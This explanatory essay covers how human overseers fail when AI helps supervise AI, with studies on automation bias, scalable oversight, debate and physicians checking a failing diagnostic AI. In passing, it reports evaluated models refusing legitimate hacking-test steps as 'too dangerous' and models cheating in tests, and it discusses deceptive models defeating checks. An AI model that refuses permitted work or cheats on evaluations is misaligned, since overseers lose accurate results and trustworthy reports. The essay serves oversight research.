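# How human overseers fail in AI-assisted oversight, and the safeguards proposed for them

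## What overseers do and the ways they fail

AI-assisted oversight means using AI to help supervise AI systems or the work they produce. The assisting AI may be the system being supervised. A human overseer directs the work and is responsible for accepting or rejecting the results. AI developers and government testing bodies now depend on this arrangement because models produce far more material than people can read. Overseers can fail in several ways, some of which psychologists knew from studies of control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed.

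Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a new model plays along with a user's delusions. In the morning she describes the behaviour in a paragraph, adds a few sample conversations and gives them to a tool such as Bloom, an open-source release from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The tool uses a model to choose what to measure, write scenarios and play the user in conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores every transcript, and a last step produces a report on the whole set. She reads a few transcripts, finds the simulated users unconvincing, rewrites her description and runs the tool again. By the afternoon she has a score and a summary, and she has to decide how far to trust them.

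The overseer's results then depend heavily on which model she chose as judge, a choice that may have taken her a minute. Anthropic's staff scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of eleven candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the human scores at 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the transcripts in the same order. The weakest candidate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.23. The numbers in her report would have looked equally tidy with either judge.

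*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a test of an AI model on 40 hacking challenges, each run ten times. The researchers, who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that the model had in several cases declined a key step as "too dangerous" or given up halfway, so the scores partly measured its willingness to do the tasks. A keyword search missed refusals with unexpected wording, so they wrote a scanner, a language model instructed to read each transcript and sort it into one of four categories. In early runs the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, and the researchers caught this, like the earlier problems, because someone was still reading the output.

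Overseers cannot read everything. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks, and many of the transcripts exceed 10,000 words. If only a thousand were that long, a full-time reader would need about four months to read them. This has led to more tools for analysing transcripts. *Transect* (2026) presents software that turns a long test run into a navigable account with links to the source. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI tools to find models cheating in its own tests.

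A day like this involves three jobs, even if one person does them all. Directing the work means choosing the question, defining the behaviour and picking the models. Judging the output means deciding whether a particular score or flag is right. Signing off means accepting the result on behalf of people who will rely on it and never open a transcript. A mistake in directing is probably the hardest to find later, because every later step inherits it. Signing off can fail in a different way, because a person can do it without having judged the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring plus intervention, and stresses that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. It warns that oversight produces an illusion of control when people have the responsibility without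 the power.

### Four failures

Over-reliance means trusting a tool more than its record justifies. Its best-studied form is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. An overseer over-relies on a summary when she accepts its conclusion that the model never cheated without opening any of the transcripts.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to hold unwelcome conclusions to a stricter standard than welcome ones. A team that hopes to release a model may spend three days dissecting the one test that came out badly and accept the nine that came out well with little scrutiny. The team may find this hard to notice because dissecting a bad result is good practice and every step may be sound, so the fault is only in treating the good results differently. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already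 believes, is closely related but doesn't require wanting the belief to be true. For example, a pessimist can favour evidence of a danger he hopes not to find.

Fatigue is the loss of attention caused by long or repetitive work. For example, a reviewer might read the first twenty flagged transcripts carefully, then clear the next eighty after reading only their opening lines. This is called approval fatigue when the work is approving requests that are nearly all harmless, as it often is for people who supervise coding agents.

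Overconfident overseers are surer of their judgments than their record warrants. They are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. For example, an overseer might read a model's clear explanation of a bug fix, feel that she understands the code, and approve a change she could not have explained herself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, cites recent work in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning.

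The evidence on fatigue in AI-assisted work is still thin. It comes mainly from a survey of about 1,500 US workers published in *Harvard Business Review*. CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* reports that about one in seven of them had felt mental fatigue from juggling AI tools. Financial Express' *What is AI 'brain fry'?* adds that heavy oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These are self-reports and correlations, so they cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* (2026) describes one respondent, a finance director who, after a long stretch of drafting with AI, could no longer tell whether the output made sense and stopped until the next day. Most people under a deadline would probably have accepted the output instead.

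Over-reliance leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Both can occur when people review test logs. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript, and an overseer who copies such a report into her findings commits an error of commission. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates the risk of omission. Most of the scanners in that study broadly tracked human graders, but the one that looked for broken tools, when run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could hardly distinguish the transcripts that people had marked as faulty from the rest. A reviewer who opened only the flagged transcripts could not have discovered this, which is why Dubois and colleagues want people to sample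 the unflagged ones too.

### What earlier automation showed

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who automate a process leave the operator two tasks, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation undermines both. Manual skill and knowledge of the plant fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when a fault occurs, and handling a fault takes more skill than normal running. Operators also lose their sense of what the process is currently doing, which manual operators used to build up by coming to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

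Overseers also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most fundamental problem is competence. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human has no clear grounds for rejecting one of them. Bainbridge called monitoring such decisions "an impossible task". Her remedies were alarms, regular practice at the controls and training on simulators. She thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

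Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and hold that oversight wears down the abilities it requires. The analogy with pilots seems to need one reservation, because an overseer of test logs can usually stop and reread, which a pilot cannot do.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put numbers on the problem. They sat 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the other half had only their instruments. Both groups knew that the instruments were always right, and the aided group knew that the aid was not. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 events called for a response. The aid was silent about six of them and gave wrong directions on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA,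 gives the counts:

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the last row, the aided students did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 where the aid failed. That trade-off is good for many kinds of work, but it is worse for safety testing, where the overseer is there to catch the cases the aid gets wrong.

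The students estimated that the machine announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so their errors did not come simply from overrating it. Those who felt that it had relieved them of monitoring made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up, Skitka gave 70 students a written emergency in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad advice have mostly failed to look at the other evidence, rather than looked at it and discounted it. If that holds for language models, putting the evidence beside the verdict should help, though a written scenario that states the percentages is very different from a busy screen.

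Experts can also trust a computer too much. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

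The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the decision. In one randomised experiment the report cites, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The report also gives a recent example of the skill loss Bainbridge described. Clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Bengio and colleagues consider the wider research on AI and critical thinking to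 be at an early stage and in need of confirmation.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which the interface affected how much people relied on AI answers when checking them against documents. People shown explanations written by a language model relied on the answers more and missed more of the errors. A tool that helped them find information without recommending a verdict reduced their reliance, perhaps by slightly too much.

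### Safeguards and their independence

There are six main kinds of proposed safeguard. Judging first, or cognitive forcing, makes people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Overseers can be asked to make fewer decisions, placed so that their attention goes to the steps that could do real damage. A second person can confirm a result before it is accepted. A different model can check the first one's work, in the hope that it makes different mistakes. An outside reviewer can examine the evidence on behalf of another organisation, ideally with no stake in the answer. A formal proof sets out a claim precisely enough for a computer to verify every step.

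A check's value depends on how independent it is of the work being checked. If the same thing misleads both the checker and the maker of the work, the checker will miss the mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. For example, a model asked whether a transcript contains a refusal may overlook one that takes the form of changing the subject, and other copies of that model will probably overlook it too. Even a different model may be less independent than it seems, since Dubois and colleagues report that model graders sometimes favour the outputs of models similar to themselves.

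An outside reviewer who receives only the developer's summary has no more information than the developer chose to include, and cannot find what the summary leaves out. A colleague whose project depends on the same release also has an interest in a favorable answer. Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs followed as many wrong directions from the aid, and missed as many events it did not announce, as the students working alone. Both members of a pair watched the same screen and received the same prompts, so neither could see much that the other could not. They may also have relied on each other to watch. Instructing students to verify every direction did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Telling them in advance about the two kinds of error cut the average number of wrong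 directions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

Overseers need knowledge of the system as well as independence from the work they check. The people who know a system best usually built it, and an outsider may miss what they would see at once, so an organisation often has to give up some knowledge to gain independence. Simple measures can provide some of both. For example, Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who label transcripts to test a scanner see neither the scanner's output nor the result the researcher hopes for. The labellers can then be the researcher's own colleagues, who know the system, but they still have to reach their own judgements.

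## Judging a model's answers with help from the model

Oversight is least independent when one person judges whether a model's answer is right and can consult only that same model. Researchers study arrangements like this as part of scalable oversight, the use of methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. They hope that a judge who knows less than the model can still get enough information from it to catch its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple ways of doing this and found no overall benefit from either.

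The preprint (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment in detail, and the published version treats it as preliminary work. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, but could not search the web. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. They told participants only that the model was right most of the time. A tutorial suggested ways to test the model, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether the answer changed.

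Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, slightly better than guessing, to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's first answer every time. The average probability they gave to that answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. It rose less when the answer was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make up for the right answers they rejected.

In 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, the participant still reached the right answer, and the researchers read those conversations to find out how. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In 20, the model supported the right answer when the participant asked, so the participant succeeded by agreeing with it. Clever questioning played no part in most of the other 12, which included four where the participant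 seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Looking for contradictions worked because GPT-3.5 was inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants began by reading two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Earlier psychological research had found that making people consider the opposite view weakens confirmation bias, and the researchers hoped the arguments would have the same effect.

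When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not, and in general they moved less towards the model's answer. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but this gain was not statistically reliable. The published version compares each group with the model alone, which scored 75%. Only the people who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model.

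The arguments also made participants' Brier scores worse. A Brier score measures how good someone's stated probabilities are. Take the probability a person gave to an answer, find how far it was from 1 if the answer was right or from 0 if it was wrong, square that distance, and average over all the questions. Giving 80% to an answer that proves right costs 0.04, and giving 80% to one that proves wrong costs 0.64, so lower scores are better. People who had read the arguments averaged 0.376, and the others averaged 0.329. (Some versions of the score count both options, which doubles the figures. The preprint doesn't specify the version, but the comparison holds either way.)

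The group with arguments was better at resisting wrong answers but had worse scores. According to the preprint, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group without arguments trusted the model more firmly. This usually improved its scores, because the model was right three times out of four. The result points to a problem with measuring overseers' skill, since a score averaged over mostly correct answers will tend to favor overseers who trust the model, whether or not they can spot its mistakes.

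Two-sided arguments still seem worth having for someone whose job is to catch errors. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers found the benefit on wrong answers in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment typically chatted for seven minutes per question, which is not much of a check. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, gave them 48 questions each over several weeks, and paid them $17.50 a question to do about 20 minutes of web research on each. All of the freelancers read a worked answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and none could use other AI tools. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to test its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing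 but cry", and the first suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had taken to mean "cry".

The suggestions didn't help. Freelancers who received them got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did slightly worse, 72% against 74%. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who had looser instructions and earned a bonus for correct answers. The preprint also includes a comparison group of ten people who did the research without any AI. They averaged 73% too, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but none of the three groups did better on average than someone who had skipped the research and copied GPT-4's answers.

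The freelancers stated a probability before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. Stating a view first is a mild form of cognitive forcing. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their written explanations suggest why. One freelancer followed all the suggestions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that it must be correct. Another, who didn't know enough to judge a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because it was right more often than not.

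Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a person looks for a contradiction and finds none, as long as the search would probably have found one. But across all the wrong answers, good research should lower confidence on average, because searches that find a contradiction should lower it by more than empty searches raise it. The freelancers' average confidence rose instead, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, in which people treat any supporting detail as evidence for the whole answer.

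GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and another possible explanation is that the easiest material to find on those questions supports the wrong answer. The model and the freelancers would then have made the same mistake for the same reason, without anyone being biased.

Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for those twelve questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. A model that misinterprets a question of evidence law is probably poor at identifying which part of its answer needs checking.

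### The bar an overseer has to clear

In both experiments, people were less accurate than the model itself. An overseer who accepts every answer without checking it catches no errors, but she is right as often as the model is. It is easy to calculate how good her judgement must be for overruling the model to improve on that.

Let p be the probability that the model is right. Let c be the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and r the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. She ends up with the right answer when the model was right and she left it alone, or when it was wrong and she corrected it:

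her accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

Always deferring gives an accuracy of p. Her judgement improves on that only if what she gains on wrong answers, (1 − p)c, is more than what she loses on right ones, pr. Rearranged, the condition is:

c / r > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the model is right, and it rises quickly as models improve. The last column of the table shows the largest share of right answers an overseer can overrule without making the final answers less accurate than the model's own, if she corrects 40% of the wrong ones.

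| Model is right | c / r must exceed | Right answers she can afford to overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 3 | 13% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

The participants who chatted with GPT-3.5 corrected 72 of 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have overruled about 18% of the right ones. They therefore corrected wrong answers at about 2.1 times the rate at which they overruled right ones, but they needed a ratio of 3 to match the model's own accuracy. At the same two rates, with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 80%, which is 15 points lower than the model alone.

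This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong in safety work. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the bar is ten times lower, falling from 19 to 1.9 for a model that is right 95% of the time. An overseer who is no more accurate than the model may still be useful for flagging possible errors, provided that someone can look into the false alarms.

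### Why an earlier experiment succeeded

Overseeing a model by talking to it had looked more promising a few years earlier. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic with a method called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and experts judge how well they did. This experiment used an answer key instead of experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. The other used questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants could look at for only five minutes.

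People who could chat with the model beat it by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The study was small, with five participants and 100 questions for each task. The researchers also left out one person from each group because those two outscored the model without help (84% and 89%) and so didn't fit the study's design.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find what had produced the gain, which the original paper had credited to strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on the exam questions, longer conversations went with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A second set of transcripts, from a replication with a stronger model, showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that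 people were answering for themselves when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

This simple strategy works well when the person knows things that the model doesn't. Suppose a model gets 60% of exam questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30% of them, spread evenly over the ones the model gets right and wrong. If she answers those herself and copies the model's answers for the rest, she will score 72%. With a model that gets 95% right, the same strategy adds only 1.5 points. She never has to evaluate what the model tells her, so the strategy gives no reason to expect that she could supervise a model that knows everything she does.

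The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern whatever strategy people used. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the results on the reading task. People couldn't have known the answers about a story they hadn't had time to read, and conversation length made no difference on that task, yet they still beat the model, so some of the original success may have come from real collaboration.

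A much larger body of evidence suggests that such successes are not typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the review, combinations are most promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperform the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse, as one would expect, since the combination has a higher score to beat when the model is more accurate. The overall loss may be out of date, since it disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

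*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind that review and suggests that the results were poor partly because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with losses when they did not. Few experiments varied such feedback directly, so the finding is tentative. It is still a concern for people who check frontier models, because they often never learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

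### When help does help

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and the people who judged them were not experts in law, surgery or Lojban. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Newer experiments have found some kinds of help that work.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied what Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise systems that may come to surpass them. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 test sentences written by Google's model Gemini was factually accurate. The researchers built a fact-checking model that searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

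The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. People would need a ratio of about 7 to improve on the fact-checker across the whole set. The researchers gave them only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of those, so the ratio people needed fell to about 1.5. The human majority got 71.3% of them right. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the machine's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

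This method fails to show people the sentences on which the model is confident but wrong. The published percentages imply about 125 such sentences, more than half of the fact-checker's errors. If a model made dangerous mistakes confidently, sending people its doubtful cases would not reveal those mistakes.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Only one raised their average accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and selected quotations but left out the model's reasoning and verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations did better than unaided raters (79.3% against 71.3%), and when it was wrong they did no worse (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the model was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *An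 Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns more generally that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer.

Quotations probably work better because a reader can judge them without relying on the model's conclusion, and they may be sound even when that conclusion is wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Showing people two full analyses that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, another disappointing result for short two-sided arguments.

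By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the doubtful sentences. The fullest version of the assistant, which showed its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate than they were on their own. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff may therefore choose one that makes them less accurate once they have more experience.

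Longer arguments may help judges more than a single exchange. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short turns each. The experiments used 507 human judges in all. Individual judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. When several judges read a debate and combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

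The debate experiment is better evidence for two-sided arguments than the GPT-3.5 experiment, but it tested an easier case. The researchers assigned the single adviser the wrong answer to argue for half the time, so deferring to it would have scored only 50%. Real overseers face a model that chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method shown, with human judges, to beat consulting a leading model of that kind, and the debate experiment did not make that comparison.

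The largest recent test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was dangerous, and compared groups of three raters with recent Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of the items, while Sonnet was right on 65.3%. But they often failed on different items, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. The two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than either model's did with the raters', so human raters were a more independent check on a model than a second model was.

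The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without saying which it preferred. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table applies the bar to their results. In the table, "overruled" means the raters got an item wrong when the model had it right.

| Raters' help, and the model compared | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overruled | Ratio | Bar |
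|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, against Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| No help, against Gemini | 36% | 22% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 22% | 11% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

With Gemini's help, the raters got 64.5% right, slightly more than the roughly 63.4% for Gemini alone. They reached this accuracy by overruling fewer right answers, but they also corrected far fewer wrong ones than people with no help. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would count this as a success, even though its overseers had become worse at catching the model's errors.

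Shi and colleagues note that these are comparisons between groups and do not establish that the help caused the differences. Still, the details are consistent with raters relying on the model. On the lie-detection items, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, which left raters little to do except agree. Raters with help were also worse at recognising detailed plans for unsafe actions. Their accuracy was 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's, compared with 89.7% without help.

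## Physicians working with an AI that gets worse

Most of the people who judged answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not have answered the questions themselves, and the models' reliability did not change throughout. Physicians are better placed to check a diagnostic AI because they have trained for the task and can examine the patient's data themselves. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether these advantages are enough when the AI begins to fail.

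Forty-eight people listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told the participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had actually scripted its recommendations. These were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken.

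Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, when the AI's was 90%, to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people judging alone. The figures for judging alone come from half of the participants, who gave an answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly during the session, so these participants could still identify heart problems by ear, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

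Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. The other 30 did not, although the AI had just given them ten wrong recommendations in a row.

### Disagreement as the only clue

Participants got no feedback on whether an answer was right, so their main clue to the AI's decline was how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If h is her accuracy and a is the AI's, they will disagree on a share h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a of the recordings. The table shows this share for the AI accuracy the researchers advertised and for the four real ones.

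| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Physician is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (advertised) | 2.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

If the AI had been as good as advertised, the physician would have been right in only one disagreement out of seven. Deferring to it was therefore sensible at the start, much as copying GPT-4's answers was. By the second block, deferring was making her perform worse, but she disagreed with the AI in about four cases in ten, up from about three, and that rise could easily have been chance. By the last block, the increase in disagreements should have been easy to notice, provided that she still trusted her own judgment.

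Among participants who answered first, confidence in the first answer had dropped by the third block, even though its accuracy held up. Trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves instead of the machine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

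### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. In the heart-sound version, the physician listens to the recording, commits to an answer and rates her confidence before she sees the AI's recommendation. She can then keep her answer or change it. Because she has to examine the evidence before the AI can influence her, this should prevent the errors people make when they skip that step. If the AI then disagrees with her, she already has reasons for her answer, and the conflict should make her examine the recording again.

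Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found earlier evidence that this can work in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed photographs of meals to 199 people online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

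When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who faced one of the three obstacles and 49% for people without any AI. The obstacles therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all the meals they made no difference (57% against 56%), and the three worked about equally well. People were most accurate on the AI's mistakes when using the designs they liked and trusted least. The gains went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

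Schlicker and colleagues expected the physicians who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation to do better too. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole session, but in the last block those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

Chance may explain much of this. The gap is one and a quarter recordings per person, and the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.09 for the last block alone. The researchers' own test of whether the two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks gives 0.037. The results are better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

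If the gap is real, poor listening is an unlikely cause. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer abandoned a correct one, and only such switches could make a participant's second answers worse than her first. For the same reason, tiredness is a less likely cause than it seems. People who judged first made 80 classifications instead of 40, but tiredness should have made their first answers worse as well. It may still have made them more willing to defer to the AI. A difference in noticing the AI's decline does not seem to explain the gap either, since three people in each group mentioned the decline unprompted.

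Self-doubt fits the data better. People who commit to an answer first feel contradicted whenever the AI disagrees, while people who see the recommendation first may never realise they would have disagreed. Judging first could therefore be more discouraging when the AI is usually wrong. The experiment can't confirm this, because people who saw the recommendation first gave no earlier answer, so the researchers couldn't measure their confidence in one.

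The order of events is another possible cause. People who judged first saw the AI's recommendation after hearing the recording, and replaying it was optional. The others heard the recording after seeing the recommendation, so the evidence was fresher when they decided. This design cannot separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of seeing the recommendation after the recording. Adding a third group that judged first, saw the recommendation and then had to listen again could help separate them.

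The AI's mistakes were also easier to see in the meal experiment. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it was wrong, the list left out the most important one. A recommendation of "normal" for a heart sound gives a physician nothing to compare with the recording. Forcing people to think may help mostly when they have information that lets them spot the AI's mistakes.

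### How far the result extends

Almost half of the participants reported no professional experience, and only 11 were senior enough for the researchers to class them as experienced physicians. Experience had no detectable effect on the results, but 11 people are too few to rule out a moderate one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a better test of expertise by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, so expertise helped considerably when the suggestion was wrong, but they still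 misrated more than half of those mammograms.

The heart-sound experiment was also artificial in ways that could matter. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, always in the same order. Its total failure coincided with the mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot say which of the two mainly affected the last block. A real malfunction would probably be subtler, and physicians would have less time to think about it, so the result is probably too optimistic. But a hospital might train its staff to look for malfunctions, which the researchers did not do.

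### Whether skills fade

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that medical AI can cause the loss of skill Bainbridge described. The 6% drop that the *International AI Safety Report* cites comes from this study.

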